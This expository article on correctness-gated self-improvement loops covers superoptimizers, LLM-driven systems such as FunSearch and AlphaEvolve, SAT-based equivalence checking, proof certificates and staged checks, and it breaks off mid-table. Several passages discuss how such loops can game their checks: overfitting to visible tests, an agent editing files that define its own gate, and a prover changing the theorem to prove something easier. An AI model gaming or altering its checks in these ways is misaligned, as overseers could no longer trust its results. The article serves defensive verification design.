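# Correctness-gated self-improvement loops for software and hardware design

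## What a correctness-gated improvement loop is

A correctness-gated improvement loop improves a circuit or software by repeated trial. One program proposes a change, a separate check tests whether the changed version still does what it must, and only a version that passes can become the starting point for the next change. Computer scientists have used such loops since the 1980s to shorten machine code. Since 2023 they have mostly used large language models to write the changes, and they have applied the loop to mathematical constructions, arithmetic circuits, the code that trains language models, and entire engineering tools.

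The loop is appealing because it can work with an unreliable source of changes. Language models can produce plausible but wrong code, and random editing produces wrong code nearly all the time. If the check catches every wrong version, the loop keeps none of them.

### One turn of the loop

The loop holds a current version of the thing it is improving, the *state*. One turn then runs as follows.

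1. The *proposer* reads the state, and often a record of earlier attempts, and produces a *candidate* to replace it.
2. The *gate* accepts or rejects the candidate. It consults an *oracle* for the verdict: a proof checker, a set of tests, or a *reference*, meaning an existing implementation whose behaviour the candidate must reproduce.
3. If the gate accepts, the loop measures the candidate's *score*, the quantity it wants to improve, such as running time or circuit area.
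4. If the candidate scores better than the state, it becomes the new state. Otherwise the old state stays and the next turn begins.

A very small function is enough to try this on. Signum returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Massalin, in *Superoptimizer* (1987), used it to show off a program that searches for the shortest machine code for a given function. A C compiler of the time turned signum into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020, a 32-bit processor. Programmers writing by hand typically needed eight, and clever ones six. Let the compiler's version be both the starting state and the reference, let the score be the number of instructions (fewer is better), and let the gate use Massalin's test inputs: −1000, 0 and 456, then every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Suppose four candidates arrive in this order:

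| Candidate | Instructions | Gate | State after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input to the output | 1 | Rejects: −1000 should give −1 | 9 instructions |
| A clever programmer's version | 6 | Accepts | 6 instructions |
| The usual hand-written version | 8 | Accepts | 6 instructions (no gain) |
| The version Massalin's program found | 4 | Accepts | 4 instructions |

The winning version contains no comparison and no jump. Its first instruction doubles the input, which moves the sign bit into the processor's carry flag. The second subtracts a register from itself and then subtracts the carry, leaving −1 for a negative input and 0 for any other. The third negates the doubled input, which sets the carry unless the input was zero. The fourth doubles the −1 or 0 and adds the carry, giving −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative input, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive input.

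That reasoning covers all 4.3 billion possible inputs, while the gate tested 2,049 of them. If the proposer had first offered a variant whose first and third instructions work on only the lower 16 bits of the input, the gate would have accepted it. That variant passes every test but wrongly returns 0 for the input 65,536. The loop would then have kept it over the correct version, because the correct version is no shorter.

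Many current systems keep an archive of accepted programs and draw on several of them for each new proposal. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) define an evolutionary coding agent as a combination of a task with an executable evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that modify them, and a search procedure that selects the inputs to the next round. They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The chain of edits from the starting program to the best final one had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest tasks, so most proposals did not lead to the best program.

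### Correctness is a condition, score is a quantity

Speed cannot make up for a wrong answer, so the loop has to treat the two differently. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, draw the line sharply for STOKE, their program for speeding up short stretches of x86 machine code: correctness is a hard constraint and performance a soft one. During the search, however, STOKE adds them together. One term of its cost function counts the output bits that a candidate gets wrong on test inputs, and the other estimates its running time. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the same sum with weights:

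cost = ω_e × (mismatch with the reference) + ω_p × (running time)

Ranking programs by such a sum alone would let an incorrect program outrank a correct one if it were fast enough. STOKE therefore returns the program with the lowest sum among those that meet the hard constraint.

Mixing the terms is useful because a falling count of wrong bits gives a search direction, while a yes-or-no verdict does not. A graded measure like this can also mislead a proposer, so the gate still needs a yes-or-no verdict. For example, if a function should round a number up to the next power of two, a program that always returns zero is useless but gets only one bit wrong per test. On three benchmarks with near misses of this kind, STOKE could not build a correct program from a random start.

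STOKE also bears on when a loop should apply its correctness gate. Its best-known result is a new version of a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library. Schkufza and colleagues report that no sequence of small, behaviour-preserving edits leads to it from the compiler's code, so a loop that gated every small edit would never have reached it. STOKE lets its working copy be incorrect during the search and applies the strict check to programs that look finished. In the terms used here, the working copy is part of the proposer, and only the program that emerges is a candidate. A language model can rewrite a whole function in one step, which makes it easier to gate every step without ruling out improvements that small correct edits can't reach.

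### Sound gates and complete gates

A gate is *sound* if it never accepts an incorrect candidate, and *complete* if it never rejects an acceptable one. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Rejecting everything makes a gate sound, but the loop then never leaves its starting state. A gate that accepts everything is complete, but the loop then optimizes the score without regard to correctness, and with signum it would arrive at the empty program.

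A false rejection wastes one candidate, and the proposer may produce another as good. A false acceptance is worse because it puts an incorrect candidate into the state, and later candidates build on it. The loop's safety depends on soundness. If the starting state is correct and the gate is sound, then by induction every later state is correct, whatever the proposer suggests. Completeness affects only how fast the loop makes progress and how far it can get.

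Practical gates usually favour either soundness or completeness. The signum tests are complete because they reject no correct program, but the 16-bit variant shows that they are unsound. STOKE's final check, a form of equivalence checking, favours soundness. It translates both programs into logical formulas and uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether any starting machine state makes their outputs differ. To keep the proofs tractable, it assumes nothing about 64-bit multiplication except that equal inputs give equal results. It therefore cannot prove that replacing a multiplication by two with a shift is correct, and it rejects the rewrite.

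Soundness also depends on assumptions and on a *specification*, which states what an acceptable candidate must do. STOKE's check assumes that programs access the stack, a region of working memory, only at fixed distances from a pointer, and its guarantee doesn't cover code that does otherwise. The four-instruction signum overwrites its own input, so it breaks any surrounding program that still needs that number, even though every output is right. STOKE addresses this problem by comparing all the registers and memory locations that later code will read, but someone has to identify those correctly.

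"Completeness" can describe either the proposer's search or the gate. When Schkufza and colleagues write that their method "sacrifices completeness", they mean that the search may miss a program that exists. They are not describing how often the gate rejects good candidates.

### What the state can be: a design, a tool or an agent

Signum is a finished design. The gate has to check one object with fixed behaviour, and once that object passes, it needs no further checking. A circuit block or a list of numbers with some mathematical property is the same kind of state.

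The state can also be a tool that produces designs. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. A correct solver must give the right answer for every formula. Their gate runs each new solver on 115 easy formulas, then on a larger set with known answers, and checks the solution or proof that comes with each answer. Even if each check is exact, the gate tests only a sample of formulas, so it can miss bugs that appear only on others. A *per-output check*, which examines each result as the tool produces it, can catch the resulting errors if users keep running it after the loop has ended.

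A faulty tool can also corrupt the score. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) applied a similar loop to ABC, a widely used program for optimising logic circuits. They warn that a single wrong rewriting rule can damage the circuits ABC produces and register as an improvement in quality. A circuit that has lost part of its logic is smaller, so it can score better. Yu and Ren therefore check the output circuits for equivalence after every code change, before scoring.

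The agent that proposes changes is the hardest state to gate. It makes proposals for tasks that nobody has set yet, so there is no reference to compare them with, and a change to the agent that helps on today's tasks may hurt on next month's. A flawed agent also produces flawed successors, and if it can edit the files that define the gate, the gate may not stay sound from one turn to the next. Yu and colleagues' loop partly revises its own agent. It also updates the written rules that guide its language models, adding a prohibition after each new kind of failure, but the researchers built the verifier and the evaluator by hand.

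So the gate has to cover more at each stage, from one object, to everything a tool will output, to everything an agent will propose. As that range grows, the gate can examine a smaller share of the relevant behaviour.

### From superoptimization to AlphaEvolve

Massalin gave the field its first name, superoptimization. Massalin's program tried every possible sequence from a chosen set of instructions, shortest first, and stopped at the first that matched the original program. The first gate was a proof procedure that reduced both programs to Boolean expressions and compared them term by term. It handled about 40 programs per second, which limited the search to three instructions. Massalin then ran each candidate on test inputs before the proof, which raised the rate to 50,000 programs per second and the reachable length to about a dozen instructions. Programs that passed the tests almost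 never failed the proof, so Massalin dropped the proof, read the passing programs by hand, and reported having yet to find an incorrect one. This gate of tests plus human approval was workable because the programs that passed the tests were few and short.

STOKE, published in 2013, replaced exhaustive listing with random edits that changed an operation, changed one of its inputs, swapped two instructions, or replaced an instruction. It could run nearly 500,000 test cases per second but fewer than 100 proofs, so the theorem prover examined only candidates that passed every test. When a proof failed, the prover returned an input on which the two programs gave different results, and STOKE added that input to the tests. Its version of the OpenSSL routine was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of a standard compiler at full optimisation, and was proved equivalent to the original.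 The method worked only on code without loops.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch, in which a language model took over the proposer's role, to open problems. The model wrote one short function inside a fixed program skeleton. An evaluator ran the resulting programs, discarded those that exceeded their time or memory limits or gave invalid output, and scored the rest. In the cap set problem, the task is to find as many points as possible in an *n*-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In four of 140 runs, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. The proposer was unreliable, but the result can be verified without trusting it, because a computer can check all 22 million triples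 of points and confirm that none forms a line. The evaluator certified the set of points, which was a finished design, and the program was only a means of generating it. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins. Any rule that respects the bins' capacity is acceptable, and the open question is how well it packs new items, which the researchers measured on separate data sets.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole files and hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, and describes its system as a "code superoptimization agent". Gemini models propose edits, and an evaluation function written by the user checks them. In a search for large graphs with a given property, for example, the function runs the evolved code, tests whether the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size, so it serves as both gate and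 score. Users can add a series of increasingly difficult tests. They can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define, such as simplicity, and discard programs based on those grades. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and a simpler but equivalent circuit for Google's AI chips. It also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used to train the language model that powers it, which shortened the training. The state in that loop was the routine, not the agent, so the gate checked only the routine.

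The method has since spread to other systems and problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to encryption code for Google's chips and returns only top-ranked correct programs to the archive. Users now write the evaluation function themselves, so the strength of the gate varies between projects even when they use the same name for the method. Even a good gate does not guarantee a trustworthy score. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs that had set new best scores on programming-contest problems, using a *held-out set* of tests that had given the loop no feedback. Two of the four systems they studied had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's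 program gained 1,606 rating points on the held-out tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its visible score had gone up.

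## How a check by proof works

A check by proof is simplest for circuits. It can settle a question about every input of a circuit without running the circuit on each one. As in STOKE's final check, the gate builds a logical formula that is true only when the candidate and the reference give different outputs, and an automatic solver looks for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds such values, they are an input on which the two differ, and the gate rejects the candidate. If the solver shows that there are none, the candidate matches the reference on every input.

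### Equivalence as a satisfiability problem

Boolean satisfiability, or *SAT*, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. Solvers take the formula as a list of *clauses*, each of which joins variables and negated variables with "or", and all the clauses have to hold. The clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" are satisfiable, because y = true makes both hold. Adding "not y" as a third clause makes the formula unsatisfiable.

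Combinational equivalence checking applies SAT to circuits without memory, whose outputs depend only on their current inputs. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, a joint circuit called a *miter*. The miter feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results of these comparisons. The two circuits are equivalent exactly when the miter outputs 0 for every input.

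Suppose the reference circuit is ab + ac, where ab means "a and b" and + means "or". The candidate is a(b + c), which needs two gates instead of three. The miter computes (ab + ac) XOR a(b + c). Both sides are 0 when a is 0, and both equal b + c when a is 1. The XOR is therefore 0 on all eight inputs, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable" and the correctness gate accepts the smaller circuit.

A second candidate, a + bc, also has two gates, so it would earn the same score. It differs from the reference on only two inputs, (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), where the reference gives 0 and the candidate gives 1. The solver reports "satisfiable" and returns one of these inputs as a counterexample. The gate rejects the candidate, and the loop can pass the counterexample to the proposer.

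Before the solver can start, a translator has to turn the gates into clauses. It gives each gate's output a variable and adds a few clauses that tie this variable to the gate's inputs. For a gate g that computes "a and b", the clauses are "not g or a", "not g or b" and "g or not a or not b", which are all true exactly when g has the right value. A final clause containing only the miter's output requires that output to be 1. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) states that an unsatisfiable result establishes equivalence "for the gate encoding". If the translator encodes a circuit incorrectly, the result applies to the incorrect encoding and may not hold for the circuit itself.

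### Rare faults and random tests

A 32-bit adder has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19. If a candidate adder gives the wrong sum for exactly one pair, a million random tests would find the fault with probability 10^6 / 2^64, about 5 in 10^14. Testing every pair at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

A loop that rewards speed can easily produce faults nearly as well hidden as a fault on a single pair. In a simple adder, the slowest signal is a carry that starts at the lowest bit and travels to the highest. A candidate that drops this carry is faster, and it fails only when both numbers have a 1 in the lowest position and, in each of the next 30 positions, exactly one of them has a 1. That happens for one pair in 2^32, so a run of a million random tests would catch the fault about once in 4,300 runs. Random tests remove candidates with common faults, so the wrong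 candidates that pass mostly have rare faults. A SAT solver that runs to completion finds a fault however rare it is.

### Large circuits and unfinished proofs

The check may take too long to finish. SAT is NP-complete, and although a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, no known method finds one quickly for every formula. Proving two circuits equivalent means showing that no input distinguishes them, which is a coNP-complete problem. Every known method for either problem can take time exponential in the size of the circuit. Equivalence checkers still handle many large circuits because the two versions being compared usually share much of their internal structure.

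SAT sweeping exploits this. *ReVEAL* (2025) and Chen and colleagues describe much the same procedure:

1. Run both circuits on random inputs and group the internal signals that have had equal values every time.
2. Working from the inputs towards the outputs, take a pair of signals from a group and use a SAT solver to decide whether they are always equal.
3. If they are, merge them into one signal, which makes the remaining miter smaller. If they are not, the counterexample can serve as a further test input and split up other false matches.

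For instance, two adders of different design may both compute the carry into every bit position. Once the checker has merged their carries for position 10, it can compare their carries for position 11 using only the merged carry and two input bits, without the twenty input bits below. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) gives the same reason for the method's power, and presents an implementation with a machine-checked proof that merging preserves equivalence.

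Sweeping works poorly on arithmetic circuits, especially multipliers. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers equal in 12 hours. An exhaustive simulation method did so in four minutes, but its memory use doubles with each added input. In one industrial circuit, the SAT solver ran for an hour on each of ten internal pairs without settling it, while simulation settled each in under two and a half minutes. Simulation failed on 16 other pairs that the solver proved almost instantly. Of 50 industrial circuits, Chen and colleagues' tool proved 23 more than ABC's built-in checker by choosing between the two methods for each pair. *ReVEAL* instead makes the two circuits more alike. It predicts which standard architecture a multiplier follows, fetches a verified multiplier of that architecture, and compares the two by SAT.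 A wrong prediction can slow the check, but it cannot make an incorrect multiplier pass, because a multiplier passes only if the SAT solver proves the two equivalent.

A check with a time limit can return a third result, "unknown", which a sound gate must treat as a rejection. This makes the gate less complete and biases the loop towards candidates that are easy to prove correct. Accepting on a timeout would be much worse, because the gate would let through any faulty circuit too complicated for the solver to finish in time, and the loop might learn to produce such circuits.

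Comparing each candidate with the current state instead of the original reference can reduce timeouts, because the candidate probably resembles the current state more closely. Equivalence is transitive, so a sound check gives the same guarantee either way. But if the check has ever accepted a wrong candidate, later comparisons with the current state will preserve the error, while an occasional comparison with the original can expose it. Splitting a large change into small provable steps also helps when such steps exist, but they did not for STOKE's best multiplication routine.

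### Certificates

A SAT solver is a large program tuned for speed, and the gate described so far accepts whatever answer it gives. A *certificate* removes most of the need for that trust. When the solver answers "satisfiable", the certificate is the satisfying assignment, and the gate can run both circuits on it to confirm that they differ. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such assignment, and this is the answer that puts a candidate into the state.

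Solvers can justify a claim that a formula has no solution with a *DRAT proof*. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) defines this as a sequence of clauses added to and deleted from the formula. A refutation ends by adding the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Each addition must preserve satisfiability, meaning if the formula had a solution before the step, it still has one afterwards. Deleting a clause can never remove a solution. Since the last formula has no solution, the first had none either.

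Philipp gives a refutation small enough to check by hand. The formula has four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof has two steps. The first step adds clause 5, which is "x". To check it, the checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails, so x must be true. The second step adds the empty clause. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. The formula therefore has no solution.

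Most steps in real proofs pass this same test, in which the checker assumes the new clause is false, follows the forced values and reaches a contradiction. DRAT also allows a step to add a clause that does not follow from the others, provided it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers need such steps when they introduce new variables.

A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that force each value. An LRAT proof lists them, in order, beside each step. The list is 1, 2 for clause 5 and 5, 3, 4 for the empty clause. The LRAT checker only follows the list, so another program can convert a DRAT proof to LRAT, and that program doesn't need to be trusted. If it makes a mistake, the list fails to produce a contradiction and the checker rejects the proof.

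For the same reason, checking needs less trusted code than finding. A solver contains simplification routines, rules for choosing the next variable, restart policies and intricate data structures, and an error in any of them can make it wrongly report "unsatisfiable". When a certificate is required, such an error produces an invalid proof, which the checker rejects, and the only loss is a candidate. The checker needs to read clauses, keep track of forced values and recognise a contradiction. In Philipp's development, the formal statement of what the LRAT checker must guarantee takes 26 lines.

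A satisfying assignment is a short certificate, with one value per variable, but proofs of unsatisfiability can grow exponentially. No proof format can keep all of them small unless NP equals coNP. Philipp's test set included proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes. A gate therefore needs time and size limits for both solving and checking, and it has to fail any candidate that exceeds any of them.

### Circuits with memory

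Most hardware stores values in registers and updates them at each tick of a clock, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as present ones. Two such circuits are equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every input sequence. *Property Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2016) expresses this as a requirement that the miter output 0 at every tick when both circuits start from the same state. A checker can copy the miter once for each of the first 20 ticks and run a SAT solver on the result, but this misses a difference that first appears at tick 21. With n registers, the miter has up to 2^n states, and a difference may take nearly that many ticks to appear. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP and coNP, both of which it contains.

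If the candidate keeps the reference's registers and changes only the logic between them, the checker can match the registers in the two designs and compare only the combinational logic. Yu and Ren can use combinational checks on circuits with registers because their version of ABC leaves the registers in place.

Otherwise the checker needs an argument that covers all time at once. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IC3-Evolve*, describe a circuit by three formulas: I(x) holds for its initial states, T(x, y, x′) holds when input y takes state x to state x′, and P(x) is the property that every reachable state should have. In an equivalence check, P says that the outputs of the two circuits agree. The certificate is an *inductive invariant*, a formula Inv that meets three conditions:

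- I(x) implies Inv(x), so the invariant holds at the start.
- Inv(x) and T(x, y, x′) together imply Inv(x′), so no step can break it.
- Inv(x) implies P(x), so the property holds wherever the invariant does.

Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at each tick and wraps around after 7. The property to prove is that it never reaches 5. This property cannot serve as its own invariant, because 3 satisfies it but the next value after 3 is 5. The invariant "the counter is even" works because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number (including when the counter wraps from 6 to 0), and 5 is odd.

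Finding the invariant is the hard part. IC3, the algorithm that Miao and colleagues work on, maintains a series of formulas, each describing a set that includes every state the circuit can reach within a given number of steps. It strengthens them by ruling out states that lead to a violation but the circuit cannot reach. When two neighbouring formulas become identical, they form an inductive invariant. Checking this invariant takes three SAT queries, one per condition, which no longer depend on the number of steps. Each query can have its own proof of unsatisfiability. If the property fails, the certificate is a sequence of inputs that leads to the violation, and a simulator can replay it.

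### Checking each output or proving the tool

All the checks so far examine one result at a time. Compiler researchers call this *translation validation*. After the compiler transforms a piece of code, a separate program compares the two versions. The alternative is to prove once that the tool can never produce a wrong result.

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) validates optimisations in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, because a proof about LLVM's 2.6 million lines of C++ was impractical. The tool translates a function before and after an optimisation into formulas for Z3, an SMT solver. SMT solvers extend SAT with numbers, arrays and other data types. Z3 then looks for an input on which the optimised function does something the original could not.

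This relation is called *refinement*, and it is looser than equality because languages such as C leave the results of some operations undefined. As *Alive2 Part 1* explains, a compiler may turn an addition with undefined overflow into one that wraps around, but not the reverse. LLVM marks some ill-defined results with a special value called poison. At the time of Lopes and colleagues' study, LLVM replaced "if x then y, else false" with "x and y". The two have the same truth table, so an ordinary equivalence check would accept the change. But if x is false and y is poison, the original gives false and the replacement gives poison, so Alive2 rejects the change.

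Alive2 is mainly intended to find compiler bugs. By publication it had led to 47 bug reports, and developers had fixed 28 of the bugs. Lopes and colleagues designed it to avoid false alarms, which in a gate would reject correct candidates, and accepted that it would miss some bugs. For example, it examines program loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. It detected 29 of 36 publicly reported bugs. It missed one that involved an endless loop, one that needed about 65,000 repetitions, and five because it assumed that a called function leaves certain local variables unchanged. A self-improvement loop that used Alive2 as its gate would need to treat "no fault within the bound" as weaker than a proof.

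Alive2 also reached no verdict on most of the changes it was given in one test. While compiling the database program SQLite, LLVM changed about 12,200 functions. Alive2 validated 2,314 of the changes and found 38 violations. It timed out on 2,102, and another 7,543 contained features it did not support. A gate that accepted only validated changes would have rejected about four in five. Across SQLite and four other programs, raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of validated changes by less than 5%.

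Language models can now help with some of the unsettled cases. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, had a model write refinement proofs for Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step. The system proved all 74 valid transformations in their test set and refuted 73 of 74 invalid ones. Alive2 timed out on ten of the valid ones. Others held for numbers of any bit width or contained loops of a restricted kind, and Alive2 can give no unbounded guarantee for these. The model, like a proposer, does not need to be reliable, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. The system must also confirm that the model has not changed the theorem or the two functions, since otherwise it could prove something easier.

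CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, is the best-known example of a proof about a whole tool. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), the theorem is that if CompCert compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the program. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) notes that the Rocq proof assistant rechecks the proof each time someone builds the compiler from source. TELEPERM XS uses CompCert for nuclear safety software and avoids the compiler's unproven extensions.

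A proof that a compiler is correct covers programs that nobody has written yet, and users need no further check at run time. But the proof applies to only one version of the compiler. If a loop edited a proven optimisation on every turn, the proof would need repair on every turn. A per-output check does not depend on how the tool works, so it remains valid after any edit. If the check is inconclusive, however, the user needs a fallback, such as the unoptimised code.

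A project can also combine the two approaches. A certificate checker is small and seldom changes, so it is a good candidate for a proof of the whole tool. Once proved correct, it can check every output of a solver that changes daily.

### What must still be trusted

Every gate has a *trusted base*, which is the code and definitions whose errors could let an incorrect candidate through. For a check by proof, the trusted base includes at least the checker, the encoding and the reference.

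Checkers are small, but they have had serious bugs. Philipp found that lrat-check, which comes with the widely used checker drat-trim, accepts a final step with no supporting list. It therefore wrongly verified that "x or y" and "not x or y" cannot both hold, although y = true satisfies them. Drat-trim itself read −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat a leading zero as marking base eight, and so accepted a refutation of another satisfiable formula. Gates that use no certificates also depend on the solver being correct. While developing Alive2, which relies on Z3's results, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could produce wrong answers.

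Formally verified checkers address this weakness. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT and a checker proved correct in the ACL2 theorem prover. That checker verified a proof of 68,667 clauses in under nine seconds, almost as fast as unverified checking. Philipp had AI agents write newer checkers and their correctness proofs, and no person reviewed the code or the proofs. One of these checkers matched the speed of the fastest unverified checker on a single processor thread, though the timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an earlier verified checker whose proof extends to the machine code.

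Even a verified checker depends on parts that its proof does not cover. In an early version of Philipp's LRAT checker, someone could swap the two commands that report success and failure, and the proof would still hold. The altered program printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of command, but the code that prints the message is still trusted without proof. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports similar problems in CompCert. The unproven code that prints assembly instructions had a bug, and the formal description of two instructions omitted that they overwrite certain registers.

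An error in the encoding can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Sundance, a recent SMT solver, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. Given a file that assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed x = 2, it returned "unsatisfiable" with a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because x cannot equal both 1 and 2. A checker can prevent this by reading the original problem itself and rejecting any assumption it does not find there. Contradictory assumptions in the encoding itself pose a related danger, since they make every query unsatisfiable and every candidate look correct. Alive2 tests for such contradictions before it compares anything.

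None of these tools can check whether the reference itself is correct. Any bug in the reference will also be in a candidate proved equivalent to it, and software without a reference needs a written specification, which can also be wrong. Alive2 depends on the manual that defines LLVM's instructions as well as on the original function, and the manual was vague about how the instruction for "if x then y, else z" treats poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings and found that different parts of the compiler used different ones. A solver could check an optimisation under any of them, but the developers had to agree on which one LLVM should follow.

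## Setting up the loop and estimating how often its gate errs

A good check protects a loop only if every candidate has to pass it. The loop must run the check before using the score, compare each candidate with the right version, reject any candidate that fails, and give the proposer no access to the checking code. Most gates will still occasionally accept a wrong candidate. Testing the gate with deliberately broken candidates helps estimate its error rates, and a short calculation then converts those rates into the expected number of errors in a run.

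### The admission procedure

The following procedure works with any oracle, from a proof checker to a test suite:

```
reference = frozen copy of the starting version
state     = reference
best      = score(reference)

repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = propose(state, feedback)
    build the candidate in a clean workspace
    accepted = true
    for each check, cheapest first:
        result = check(candidate, reference), with a time limit
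        write the result to the log
        if result is not "pass":     # fail, crash, timeout, unknown
            accepted = false
            stop checking
    if accepted:
        new = score(candidate)
        if new beats best by more than the margin:
            state = candidate        # promote
            best  = new
    write the candidate, its parent and the decision to the log
    feedback = the part of the log that the proposer may see
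```

Test inputs, tolerances, time limits, the compiler and the checker all affect the verdict, so they stay frozen along with the reference's source code. Before the first turn, the builder of the loop should run the reference through the gate. If the gate rejects its own reference, either the gate or the specification is wrong. The builder can safely make the gate stricter during a run, as when STOKE adds each counterexample to its tests, but should then recheck the current state, which has passed only the older gate.

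Any result other than "pass" counts as a rejection. Miao and colleagues apply this rule strictly in their loop for improving the circuit checker IC3. Each new version must supply a certificate for every problem it reports as solved. The loop rejects the version if any certificate is missing or fails, however fast the version is. A version that runs out of time on a problem and reports no result loses points but can still pass the gate.

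This rule excludes some good candidates. *Veritas* (2026) compares systems that use a language model to write a verifier for each task. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the system whose finished verifiers performed best ranked near the bottom overall because a third of its candidates received no verdict.

Scoring only the candidates that pass the gate saves money, because scoring is often the expensive step. In Yu and Ren's loop for the circuit optimiser ABC, a full cycle takes two to three hours on 87 machines and costs $60 to $80 in language-model fees. Yu and Ren report that, with the equivalence check placed before scoring, more than 90% of the model's input and output went into working on valid versions. The loop must also score the same compiled file that it checked. If it rebuilds the candidate with faster compiler settings before timing it, the gate will not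 have checked the program being scored.

Promotion is the only step that changes the state, so rolling back a failed candidate means discarding it. The margin in the procedure guards against noise. If timings vary by 2% from run to run, a loop that promotes every apparent gain of 1% will promote some candidates that are no faster. Miao and colleagues also require that the new version not do unacceptably worse on any group of problems, even if its average improves.

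The log becomes useful when someone finds a fault late. Miao and colleagues keep every patch, measurement and certificate. Yu and colleagues require each new version of their SAT solver to come with three files: what the change should achieve, what changed, and what happened. If a fault persists in every version after the one that introduced it, a binary search can find that version among 50 promoted versions with six checks. The builder can then return to the last good version. A log also supports a stopping rule. For example, Yu and Ren's loop requests human help after more than ten failed attempts in a row.

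### What staged checks save

Suppose that building a candidate and running a quick test takes 10 seconds, the full test suite takes 5 minutes and a proof takes an hour. If 40% of candidates pass the quick test and 30% of those pass the suite, the average cost per candidate is

10 + 0.4 × 300 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 3,600 = 562 seconds.

Running all three checks on every candidate would take 3,910 seconds per candidate, about seven times as long. The proof still accounts for 432 of the 562 seconds, so it is worth adding tests just before it. A 30-second test that rejected half of the candidates now reaching the proof would add about 4 seconds per candidate and save 216.

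Reductions in compute of this size occur in practice. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which stored intermediate results a language model can discard. In a run of 1,500 iterations, about 12% of candidates survived the staged evaluation, and the stages cut compute about eightfold. The early stages must have used very little compute, because the largest reduction possible with a 12% survival rate is 1/0.12, or about 8.3-fold.

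*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) uses such stages in a loop that evolves programs to shorten the text given to a language model. The first stage runs a candidate on two samples without calling any model, and rejects it if the output is empty, is not text or has the wrong length. Survivors go on to a sixth of the samples, and only the most promising reach the full set. The middle stage partly judges quality, so it may drop a candidate that would have done well on the full set. Dropping such a candidate makes the search less complete but does not let a wrong one through.

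Early stages miss faults that appear only in demanding cases. Yu and colleagues' gate starts with 115 easy formulas. The full evaluation that follows uses 400 formulas and occupies 800 machines for about an hour. Over 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some of the 400 formulas, four gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine were much slower than before.

If the checks reject candidates independently, the average checking time is shortest when the checks run in order of running time divided by probability of rejection, lowest first. Running the fastest check first is a good rule, but sometimes another order takes less time. For example, a 5-second check that rejects 1% of candidates has a ratio of 500, and a 60-second check that rejects half has a ratio of 120. Running the 60-second check first takes 62.5 seconds on average, compared with 64.4 seconds if the 5-second check runs first.

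Adding a stage can lower the false acceptance rate but not raise it, because wrong candidates must pass one more check. The size of the drop depends on whether the stages miss the same faults. Two test suites that each miss 10% of wrong candidates will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same candidates. Extra stages can also reject more correct candidates. If each of three stages independently passes 97% of them, only about 91% pass all three.

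### Why correctness needs a veto

Suppose a loop has no gate, and ranks candidates by 0.9 × (share of tests passed) + 0.1 × (speedup over the reference).

| Candidate | Tests passed | Speedup | Weighted sum | With a veto |
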